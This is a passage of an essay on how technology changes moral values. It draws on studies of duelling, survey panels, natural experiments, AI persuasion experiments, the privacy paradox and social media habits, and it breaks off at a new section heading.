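The claim that moral change involves concepts has three versions. The weakest is that moral change often involves concepts, but not always, so a growing expectation of quick replies could alter a society's morality even if nobody ever put it into words. A stronger version is that moral change always involves concepts, so the expectation becomes a moral matter only when people start to apply a word like "duty" to it. The strongest is that every moral change also modifies a concept or creates a new one. For example, someone who extends ownership to objects in a virtual world would end up with a different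 concept of ownership.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the middle claim plausible but don't try to prove it. Some of its appeal may come from how moral change is defined. If nothing counts as moral change until people apply a moral concept to it, then all moral change will involve concepts. But Lena could feel guilty about an unanswered message long before anyone in her office spoke of a duty to respond. The weakest claim is enough to explain the history of brain death. It also implies that concepts can slow change down, because people who insist on classifying a new situation under an old concept may never feel that their values need revising.

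### Pistols and meat

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, looked for patterns in four larger moral shifts. One was the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. Gentlemen had long fought duels with swords, which few other men owned or knew how to use. During the eighteenth century they increasingly switched to pistols, which took less skill. Early pistols were so inaccurate that fewer duellists died. As pistols improved, duellists kept the risk down by standing further apart and discouraging the use of sights. Hardly anyone carried pistols, so somebody had to fetch them, which gave tempers time to cool.

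The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that duelling lost its connection with honour partly because the middle classes took it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made it possible for tradesmen and businessmen to duel. Gentlemen valued the duel because it was exclusive, so it no longer did much to prove a man's standing once shopkeepers could fight one too. Duels had once protected men's reputations, but as the popular press began to make fun of duellists, fighting one could make a man look ridiculous.

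The historian Robert Shoemaker, on whom Hopster and colleagues rely for many of the details, rejects the central step in this explanation. His London records show that the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen at the end of the eighteenth century, although the share of other men had risen. Shoemaker thinks gentlemen came to associate honour with gentleness and self-control, and found other ways to defend it, such as going to court or publishing a statement in a newspaper. If he is right, pistols changed how men duelled but did little to end duelling.

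Concern for animals has grown in Western countries. In a 2015 American survey, nearly a third of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production and consumption in Europe and North America have risen steadily since the 1960s. Technology has helped both the meat industry and its critics. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and industrial buildings keep the animals out of sight. Activists use hidden cameras to show the public what happens inside.

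Hopster and colleagues suggest that meat substitutes could help change how people treat farm animals, though they warn that firm predictions may be premature. Many people who dislike factory farming eat meat anyway because they enjoy the taste. Meat grown from cells would let them act on a value they already hold, so it could change their behaviour without changing their values. But it could also affect their values, because people who see no acceptable alternative to a practice tend to regard it as natural and may never ask whether it is wrong. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has similarly argued that moral objections to slavery became much more effective once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

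Hopster and colleagues conclude from these two cases, and from those of the contraceptive pill and the plough, that technology has no single role in moral change. It can let people do things they couldn't do before, or change what they gain and lose by their actions. It can unsettle an established norm, as pistols may have done, or help keep one in place for centuries. Some people also use it deliberately to try to change their society's morals, and others use it to try to stop them.

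### What the machine leaves open

None of these researchers believes that technology determines what people value. Hopster and colleagues explicitly reject that view, and Danaher and Sætra point to the influence of ideologies, institutions and material conditions. Van de Poel and Kudina hold that technology creates situations that prompt people to think again, and that people may change their values through that thinking. Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology already seemed to have played a noteworthy part, so their study can't show how often new technology leaves people's values unchanged.

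The history of brain death supports a modest view of technology's influence on values. Members of the Harvard committee debated whether to redefine death or only set criteria for irreversible coma, and ventilators would have worked equally well either way. Barnard had already transplanted a heart under the old definition. Not everyone has accepted the new one. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* (2012) argues that Muslim communities should not treat brain death as death, although hospitals that serve them use the same machines.

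## How much have values changed, and how much is technology's doing?

Histories like those of duelling and the ventilator can't show how much people's values change in general, and Hopster and colleagues say they did not set out to reveal new causal connections. Researchers need surveys that repeat the same questions for years to measure the change, and they also need a way to know what would have happened without a technology before they can trace the change to it.

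Surveys usually mix questions about values, attitudes and behaviour. A question about values might be whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Attitudes are views for or against something in particular, such as divorce, and they depend on what people believe about the facts as well as on their values. Behaviour includes things like going to church. As with Hanna, a change in one of the three need not mean a change in the others.

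### Countries since 1981

The World Values Survey has interviewed samples of adults around the world since 1981. Many researchers expected countries' values to become more alike as the countries grew richer and more connected, and some evidence seemed to support this. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. But countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart if some move faster.

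Jackson and Medvedev measured the distance between countries directly, by calculating how widely national averages were spread on 40 questions that the survey had repeated throughout. About 406,000 people in 76 countries had answered them. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reports that the spread grew by 28 percent between 1981 and 2022. For one value, obedience, it grew by 42 percent. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the first survey there to 18 percent in the latest, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32 to 49 percent. The largest increase was for an attitude, whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the spread more than doubled.

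The survey has added countries over the years, which could distort the comparison, but Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern among countries that took part repeatedly. In the 33 countries with data from each decade, they found that values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the gap showed no clear further change in the 2010s, when smartphones and social media spread.

Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the money and choices to live by values they already held. He thinks people tend to imagine instead that it affects everyone in much the same way. In Hong Kong, the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from about 19 to 52 percent, while in Canada, where incomes grew at a similar rate, it fell slightly.

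China's rice-growing regions, where villages had to share irrigation and labour, are still more collectivist than its wheat-growing ones. As the country's output per person rose from roughly $100 to $10,000 after 1982, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. It should have fallen if economic growth dissolved old differences. However, Talhelm measured collectivism by behaviour recorded in the census, such as divorce and living alone. China also has only about thirty provinces, so the increase could partly be chance.

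Schooling may shape values more than wealth does. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. Those with more education tended to hold values closer to Western ones, and the researchers found no such pattern for income or social status. But they compared people with different amounts of schooling, so the study can't show that schooling changed anyone's values.

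These results are evidence against the idea that a technology pushes every society towards the same values. They don't show whether it pushes different societies in different directions, because national averages also reflect everything else that happened in those decades.

### The same people twelve years later

The World Values Survey interviews new people each time, so it can't show whether any individual has changed. Panel studies track individuals by returning to the same people, but few have lasted long enough to reveal much about values. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most panel studies of adults' values covered between three months and three years.

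*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020, when most of the smartphone's spread took place. To measure values themselves, the researchers asked participants about guiding principles such as freedom and family security, and reconstructed nine of Schwartz's ten basic values from the answers.

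The average correlation between a person's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020 was 0.61, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group.

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who cared more than others about a value, such as security, still did so later. The average correlation was 0.44 over the whole twelve years, but it was already only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009. It is hard to believe that people changed their values a lot within a year and then hardly at all for another eleven. More probably, the correlations are low largely because the questions measure values roughly and people answer them a little differently each time.

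The millennials did change in a consistent direction, coming to care more about security and other people's welfare and less about excitement and social recognition. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found in German panels that values continue to develop in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. The Dutch study included only 106 millennials, however, and many of them were leaving home or starting families during it. None of its items concerned privacy, so it can't show whether other people changed as Hanna may have.

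Hedonism followed a different pattern from the other values. Millennials cared much more about comfort and pleasure than the oldest generation did, but no generation came to care more or less about either over twelve years. As the oldest people die, the Dutch will care more about pleasure on average, even if no individual's values have changed in that direction.

### How a society changes when few people do

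In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which interviews Americans about their opinions and habits, dropped the question. A society can change a great deal without millions of people changing their minds.

Suppose a country has five generations of equal size. From the oldest to the youngest, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent approve of some practice, so overall approval is 40 percent. Then the oldest generation dies and a new one grows up, 70 percent of whom approve. Overall approval rises to 50 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

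Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often people change their minds. They used 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour, which the same adults answered three times over a four-year period between 2006 and 2014. If people's views change lastingly, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only vary around settled views, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

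For example, 2,259 people said in each of three interviews whether a woman who has been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If they were all just wavering, about half, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because the expected 129 would include some people who had changed their minds for good. Allowing for them raises the estimate to 37, which is still under 2 percent of the sample.

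Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. By their count, less than 1 percent of people changed for good on most questions, and no more than 5 percent did on any question. Lasting change was sometimes concentrated among the young. For instance, evidence of lasting change on whether other people can be trusted disappeared after age 30.

Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, probably because the issue was so prominent in those years. Americans also became more favourable to legal marijuana during the period, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

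*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same questions with a different statistical method, treating each group of respondents separately. Settled views were the better fit for 71 percent of the resulting 536 sets of answers, and lasting change was the better fit for 16 percent. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group, and all three concern behaviour: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home, and went to bars. Technology probably contributed to the change in newspaper reading, since news was moving online, but people could make that switch without any change in how much they valued being informed.

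If something moves everybody's answers by the same amount, the first method treats this as a shift in the average and doesn't count it as people changing their minds. The method could therefore miss an effect of technology, such as the spread of mobile phones. The second analysis partly removes this worry, because a model with no shift in the average fitted 83 percent of the sets of answers acceptably. Four years is a short time, though, and a slow shift could still go undetected.

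Other researchers have found more change in adults. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, which covers 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, supports the view that early experience has a lasting effect but adults can still change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change without also asking how much. Many people may change a little, and Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) add in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that the earlier methods can't distinguish this from a large change in a few people.

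Generational replacement doesn't explain every trend either. The news site PsyPost describes an analysis of men's and women's political attitudes in which, on nearly every issue, events that affected all generations at once mattered more than differences between generations.

If Hanna resembles the Americans in these panels, her habits are more likely to have changed permanently than her views. A niece who got her first phone at eleven is more likely to have new values. But the niece may never have held the old ones, so a survey that followed her from age eighteen would record no change. To learn how phones affected people's values, researchers would need to start surveying people in childhood.

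### Moral judgments that change within days

Some of the change in any survey's results comes from people answering the same question differently for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is for moral judgments, to find out whether an AI system that learns from people's choices can treat those choices as stable.

The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. In each session, participants read 60 descriptions of pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder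 to recognise.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it less often when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were evenly divided. These answers were attitudes to particular cases, so someone who gave the kidney to the patient with more children on Monday and to the one with more years to live on Wednesday may have valued both considerations equally throughout.

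Participants' choices also showed signs of more systematic change. Keswani and colleagues used each session's choices to estimate how much weight a participant gave to each fact about the patients. The estimates from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants relied more and more on the consideration that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut, since their choices would look the same in both cases.

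Keswani and colleagues therefore give no figure for how much of the movement was real change. They did sort participants into stable and unstable groups, but they split them at the median, so the group sizes don't measure it either. They argue that choices alone can never show how much of the change was real, because choices don't record people's reasons. Asking people for their reasons would help, but their answers don't always match their choices. The most consistent participants, for example, said they had considered more of the patients' details than their choices suggested.

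The study lasted only days and involved no real patients, but it shows why before-and-after stories are weak evidence. If someone judged a hard case differently after buying a phone, the phone might not be the reason. Researchers need a comparison group of people who answered the same questions but didn't buy one.

### Television, the pill and the plough

Sometimes a technology reaches one place before another for reasons unrelated to what people in either place value. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the places that get it later can serve as the comparison group.

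Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied rural India between 2001 and 2003, as cable television reached some villages but not others. Where it arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, or to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more independence and had fewer children. Some of these differences were as large as those associated with about five years of schooling. The fall in births suggests that more than survey answers changed, although women might also have learned from television which answers sounded modern.

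In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea used the gradual expansion of Globo, the network that made most of the country's soap operas, to study how the programmes affected births. The heroines usually had one child or none, at a time when large families were common. Women who lived within reach of Globo's signal had fewer births, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Because the study measured births rather than attitudes, we can't tell from it whether viewers came to want smaller families or already wanted them and saw that other people would accept it. The researchers found evidence that the soap operas were responsible, so the study doesn't show that television reduces births regardless of what it broadcasts.

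The effect of the contraceptive pill is harder to interpret. American regulators approved it in 1960, but in many states a young unmarried woman could not get it without her parents' consent until the law changed about ten years later. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz compared states that changed their laws at different times and found that women with earlier access married later, and that more of them entered professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers later attributed delays in marriage and motherhood mainly to legal abortion and found that access to the pill had little effect.

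Even if Goldin and Katz are right, they measured behaviour, which can change without a change in values. A woman who had always wanted to be a surgeon could now start a long training with less fear that a pregnancy would end it. Stigler and Becker would attribute her decision to that lower risk rather than to a change in her preferences. Her parents may later have changed their view of what a daughter should do with her life, but the study didn't measure that.

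The plough provides the best evidence that a technology can affect attitudes over the very long run. The economist Ester Boserup argued that because ploughing required upper-body strength, men took over farming where people used ploughs, while women did much of it where people used hoes. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that the descendants of plough users still hold less equal views about men and women. They are more likely, for example, to say that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and fewer of the women work outside the home.

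Societies that already kept women at home might have been readier to adopt the plough. Alesina and his co-authors therefore compared places whose soil and climate suited wheat and barley, which benefit more from ploughing, with places suited to millet and sorghum. They also compared children of immigrants raised in the same country under the same laws, and still found differences that matched their ancestors' farming, though most of these people had presumably never used a plough. However, soil and climate could have influenced family life in other ways, and nobody surveyed the first farmers who used ploughs. The historian Ian Morris proposes more broadly that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values in general, but no natural experiment could test that.

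Together, the four cases make it likely that technology, or what people do with it, can change attitudes. None of them measures how much of the change recorded by the World Values Survey is due to technology.

### Talking to an AI assistant

Researchers can test how AI assistants affect attitudes by randomly assigning people to talk to one, whereas they can't run an experiment on how the plough changed villages over a thousand years. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with nearly 77,000 British adults, using 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. They instructed the models to persuade, and the models shifted people's attitudes. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained among the participants they contacted again.

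Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and it had not recovered two months later. They had changed their minds about what happened, which doesn't require any change in their values.

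A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues comes closer to everyday convenience. About 1,500 people wrote a short piece on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that suggested sentences favouring one side. Those people's writing leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. The assistant only offered to save them some typing and never debated the question with them. But the survey came soon after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the influence lasted.

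All three experiments measured attitudes or beliefs, and none lasted long enough to show whether years of using an assistant would change a person's values. A longer experiment of the same kind could still miss part of the effect. Lena started answering messages at night because everyone else in her office did, so an experimenter who had given a phone only to her would have seen no change.

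## Does choosing convenience show that a value has been given up?

Most research on value change relies on what people say about themselves. A sceptic can object that this is weak evidence, because people can tell an interviewer that privacy matters without giving anything up, whereas turning down a discount to protect their address costs them money. On this view, what people accept shows what they care about, and Hanna gave up on privacy when she let the transit app track her.

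Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, calls this the "behavior valuation argument" and quotes several of its defenders. The law professor James Cooper says that surveys show only that privacy has some value, as most things do, and that policymakers need to know how readily people will trade it away. The economist Caleb Fuller adds that people ask for more privacy when they don't have to consider what they would give up for it. Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, thinks most people "don't mind paying with their data" and sees no proven need for regulation to protect them.

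### Pizza and privacy

The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do to protect it. In a German experiment, two online shops sold the same DVDs. One charged a euro less but asked for customers' monthly income and date of birth, while the other asked only for their year of birth and favourite colour. Three-quarters of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, yet nearly all of them bought from the cheaper shop. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, notes that even when the prices were equal, participants showed no preference for the shop that asked for less information.

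In 2014, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a larger test possible by giving undergraduates Bitcoin to experiment with. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied how the students chose a digital wallet and what they were willing to disclose. According to Stanford News' *Pizza over privacy* (2017), the researchers offered one group a free pizza in return for the email addresses of three friends, and an overwhelming majority accepted. Students who had said they were sensitive about privacy gave up the addresses about as readily as everyone else.

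The pizza result supports the sceptic, although it measured how the students treated other people's privacy, since the addresses belonged to their friends. The students' choice of wallet is harder for the sceptic to use. Each of the 3,108 students chose from four wallets with different privacy features, and the order on the screen swayed many of them. Telling them more about the privacy features made little difference. People don't value a wallet for being listed first, so if moving it up the list changes who picks it, the picks are a poor measure of how much those people value privacy.

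Websites can influence people's choices in the same way. *Designing Consent* reports an experiment that varied the banners asking visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let sites track them. When an option took extra clicks to reach, users shifted towards whatever was easier, and many closed the banner without choosing.

The sceptic can fairly reply that people who cared a great deal about privacy would have made the extra clicks. Their behaviour probably rules out the idea that most of these people would go to great lengths to avoid a cookie. But they were deciding about cookies while trying to read something else, so the choice may not show how much they value privacy in general.

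### One trade at a time

Solove argues that there is no paradox, because people answering a survey are talking about privacy in general, while people buying a DVD are judging how likely one shop is to misuse a few specific facts. Strict European data law protected the German customers, who may have seen little danger in telling a shop what they earned. A woman who sells her address to a retailer for a dollar, expecting a few catalogues, would behave differently if the buyer were a stalker.

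He finds support in a study of social media profiles by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Many participants listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, which people usually consider sensitive. But the odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women. Women probably expected more unwanted calls, so the difference reflects the risk they faced and needn't mean they value privacy more than men do.

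People can also value privacy for others without wanting much of it themselves. Someone with nothing to hide may still think journalists and their sources need it, or be glad to have a right she seldom uses.

The amounts of money people name are an unreliable measure of how much they value privacy, too. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month to get privacy but demanded $80 a month to give it up. People often ask more for something they have than they would pay to get it, but this gap is unusually large. A sceptic who infers the value of privacy from what people accept has to say which figure is right, and why.

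However, Solove goes too far when he treats decisions about risk as almost no evidence of what people value. How much risk someone will accept depends partly on how bad she thinks the outcome would be. A person who gave her records to every company that asked, knowing what each would do with them, would be showing that she didn't much mind. A single trade is weak evidence of how much she minds, for the same reasons that Hanna's four minutes were hard to interpret, but a long and varied series of trades is stronger evidence.

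Even a long series of choices can give a false picture of a person's values if present bias, habit or other people's behaviour pushes all the choices in the same direction.

### Tonight and next Tuesday

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. Suppose Hanna can spend tonight on the sofa, which is worth 6 units to her, or sort out her phone's privacy settings, which will give her peace of mind worth 10 units tomorrow. If she counts anything later than today at half its worth, the 10 units become 5, and she picks the sofa.

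Suppose she instead decides a week ahead what to do next Tuesday. Both rewards are in the future, so she halves both. Ease is then worth 3 units and peace of mind 5, so she plans to do the settings. When Tuesday comes, the ease is immediate and worth 6 again, while the peace of mind is still worth 5, so she stays on the sofa.

Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If Hanna halved the worth of a reward for every day she had to wait, she would choose the sofa both times. A week ahead, the sofa's 6 units would shrink to 6/128, or about 0.047, and the 10 units that come a day later would shrink to 10/256, or about 0.039. The biased Hanna changes her mind because the sofa gets a bonus only when she can have it at once.

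Someone who saw her only on Tuesday evenings would conclude that she doesn't care about her settings, even though her plans suggest that she cares a lot. Her plans don't necessarily show her real values either, because people also plan badly. They sign up for evening classes and forget how tired they will be. The reversal shows that her choice on Tuesday isn't enough to establish whether she has given up the value, but it doesn't prove that the plan was wise.

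Cofone explains that uncertainty, rather than temptation, can also lead a perfectly rational person to reverse a choice. Suppose a firm offers Hanna $100 now or $150 in a year, and she thinks it has an even chance of collapsing within three months and will otherwise be safe. The $150 is worth $75 to her on average, so she takes the $100. If the firm instead offers $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen, both payments depend on its survival. They are worth $50 and $75 to her, so she waits for the larger one.

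Cofone tells the two apart by what people will pay for. Someone who knows she will be tempted should pay to restrict her later choices, while someone who is uncertain should pay to keep her options open. He offered 357 Americans either a $7 Starbucks voucher, if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher with no publication. They could decide at once, or wait a week and learn more about the website. All the vouchers arrived on the same day.

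When deciding at once and waiting were both free, 22 percent of participants put off the decision. When waiting reduced the voucher by a dollar, 14 percent still waited. In another group, where deciding at once cost a dollar, 61 percent waited and only 10 percent paid to lock in their privacy. Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation when people disclose data.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 17 people paid to wait, and 12 paid to lock in their privacy. Most of those who waited in the last group may just have wanted the extra dollar. Cofone also points out that people could be tempted to use an app and disclose their data as a result. That fits Hanna better than it fits the Starbucks customers, because she has no urge to tell a company where she is but, at ten to five, badly wants to know when to leave.

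### An hour less on the phone

People's choices today also depend on what they chose last month. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Using social media less for a while had made them want it a little less, even though nobody had tried to persuade them that it was a waste of time.

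Habits aren't always bad. Stigler and Becker's music lover also wants more music because she has heard a lot of it, and she is better off. To find out whether people were using their phones more than they wanted to, Allcott and colleagues gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Using it was optional, and 89 percent did. The group's phone use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They probably wouldn't pay to limit their app use if the time they spent already reflected what they wanted.

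Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use social media 48 minutes less a day, a 31 percent reduction. Habit partly explains the high figure, because each evening of overuse makes the next more likely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) also found in *Digital Addiction*, their original paper on the experiment, that people pay little attention to how their habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

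Individual results varied widely around the average. For 22 percent of participants, lack of self-control added less than ten minutes a day, and for 13 percent it added more than a hundred. About 42 percent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting their limits, so adding such a tool to everyone's phone would probably do less. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became popular.

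Even at face value, the 31 percent figure leaves more than two-thirds of the use unexplained by weak self-control. Allcott and colleagues stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. Someone who spends two hours a day on Instagram may want to spend an hour and twenty minutes. Her two hours overstate how much she values Instagram, but they don't show that she would be happier without it.

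### Fifty-nine dollars to leave

A person with perfect self-control and no bad habits can still choose something she wishes didn't exist. Lena was in this position when she answered messages at night because her colleagues did. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is among American college students who use TikTok and Instagram.

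The researchers first asked more than 1,000 students how much money each would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everybody else kept using theirs. A randomly drawn price decided the deal, a standard procedure that ensures nobody gains by exaggerating. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists would normally take these sums as the benefit people get from the product.

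Next, the researchers asked how much money users would need if all the participating students at their university were paid to leave too. The amounts fell to $40 and $36, because the apps are less useful when fewer friends are on them.

Finally, they asked whether users would want all the participating students, themselves included, to deactivate their accounts, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that to happen. Users were now willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone deactivate TikTok and $10 to have everyone deactivate Instagram. About 64 percent of TikTok's users and 48 percent of Instagram's would have preferred a world without the app.

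These answers are consistent with each other. Take a TikTok user who gave exactly the average answers, and count a month in which nobody uses the app as zero. A month in which everyone uses it, including her, is worth minus $28 to her. A month in which everyone except her uses it is worth $59 less, or minus $87. She can't make everyone else quit, so she can choose only between minus $28 and minus $87. She keeps the app, and anyone who watches her scroll will assume that she likes it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

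The students had reason to take the question seriously, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45 percent. The researchers also repeated the experiment with map apps, to check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or phones. Students placed a high positive value on maps even when asked about everyone losing them.

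The comparison with maps doesn't rule out every other explanation. A student might pay to shut down TikTok because she thinks it is bad for her classmates, without feeling trapped herself. Students without an account were willing to pay even more than users, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Some may have felt left out, and others may have disapproved of the apps. But the basic result has held up in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025).

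Hanna's phone probably contains both kinds of app. Like maps, her route planner is useful whether or not her friends have it. Sharing her location with her friends is more like Instagram, since she would miss their evenings out if she alone stopped. She could stop without missing out only if the others stopped too, which is why people sometimes turn to pacts or laws.

### The case against convenience

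The legal scholar Tim Wu argues more broadly in *The Tyranny of Convenience* that convenience makes people's decisions for them and overrides their true preferences. For example, he says he prefers to brew his coffee, but instant coffee is so easy that he hardly ever does.

The example is weaker than it looks, because Wu may like brewed coffee better and still have a good reason to drink instant on a busy morning. In that case convenience hasn't overridden his preference, since he is also weighing the effort of brewing. His complaint would be stronger if he spent the ten minutes he saved on something he cared about less than the coffee.

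Wu is more persuasive about what happens to the alternatives. Once people own washing machines, washing clothes by hand seems irrational, and someone who refuses to carry a phone starts to look like a crank. As Amazon gets easier to use, more people use it, which makes it more powerful and even easier to use. In the Columbia Magazine interview *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, he adds that customers could buy elsewhere, but small nuisances such as typing in a card number keep them from doing so. If so, choosing the convenient shop becomes weaker evidence each year of what its customers value.

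Wu worries most that convenience removes the struggles that help give life meaning. One objection is that it mostly removes struggles that people don't miss. Few people found meaning in scrubbing sheets, and those who no longer have to can spend the time on things they value more. Wu accepts much of this. He says that convenience makes life less arduous, especially for those with the most drudgery to do, and can let people do things that once seemed too much trouble.

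The disagreement is therefore about which efforts are worth keeping, and counting the minutes saved can't settle it. The answer depends on whether the effort was part of what the person valued. Hanna doesn't value waiting at a bus stop, so an app that shortens the wait takes only some privacy from her. But if she enjoyed finding her own way around an unfamiliar town, a map that does it for her removes the thing she enjoyed. The answer also depends on how she uses the time. Saving four minutes is worthwhile if she spends them with her child, but it may not be if she spends them scrolling.

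People are now having the same argument about handing tasks to AI and other automated systems. In Comment's *Being Driven by Our Cars* (2026), Dave Sikkema describes driving his family from Texas to Ontario in a new minivan that steered itself back into its lane and braked before he did. He was impressed for the first hour, but then he began getting alerts to keep his hands on the wheel and consider taking a break. His wife was glad she no longer had to correct his driving. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding essay of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that people should ask who they hope to become before they decide what to do about AI. Both show that educated people are uneasy about what they gain from such tools, but neither essay measures what anyone has lost.

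### Which choices to look at

The sceptic is right that conduct is evidence. Part of Allcott and colleagues' evidence that people wanted to use their phones less was their willingness to pay for limits. Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the trap by offering students a choice that ordinary life doesn't give them. Both studies used better-designed choices to correct the impression that everyday choices had given.

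An everyday choice can still show that someone was wrong about herself. A student who says she would never give away a friend's address, and then does so for a pizza, has overestimated her loyalty. But the trade shows only that keeping the address private mattered less to her than the pizza in that situation. She may still have cared about it, and nobody can conclude that she has stopped valuing privacy without knowing what she would have done before.

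One could learn more about Hanna by asking her on Sunday, when she isn't about to miss a bus, to set her phone's permissions for the coming week. One could also pay her to do without the app for a month and see whether she wanted it back, or ask what she would pay for all her friends to stop sharing their locations at once. If she knew who received her records and chose to be tracked every time, she would have a hard time persuading anyone that privacy still mattered much to her in her own life, though she might vote to protect other people's.

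If instead she switched tracking off for the week, didn't miss it after a month, and offered $20 for her friends to stop, then fifteen years of growing convenience would have changed what she does far more than what she values. She couldn't learn from either result how much privacy ought to matter to her.

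## Should a change be judged by the old values or the new?

Suppose a shop offers Hanna a pair of glasses that record everything she sees and let her search it later. If she refuses, she will go on thinking much as she does now. If she buys them, she will get used to never forgetting a name or losing her keys, and her idea of a good life will shift. Five years on, she would rate the two lives out of ten like this:

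| Who is rating | Life without the glasses | Life with the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna, if she refused | 8 | 2 |
| Hanna, if she bought them | 3 | 9 |

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) call a decision self-reinforcing when the person making it will be glad of her choice either way. If she is deciding whether to buy a new technology, she would learn very little from a survey of contented owners, because the people who refused it are contented too.

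Later approval can even favour a choice that was plainly bad. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She should wait, even though if she conceives now she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait and have a different one.

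Earlier disapproval is no better as a guide. A man who believes at twenty that women make poor doctors would be dismayed to learn that he will think otherwise at forty. If his earlier judgment settled the matter, nobody could be right to give up a prejudice.

Sometimes we can't settle a choice by asking which option the person will later approve of. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who knows that he will want to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single.

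### A promise to a younger man

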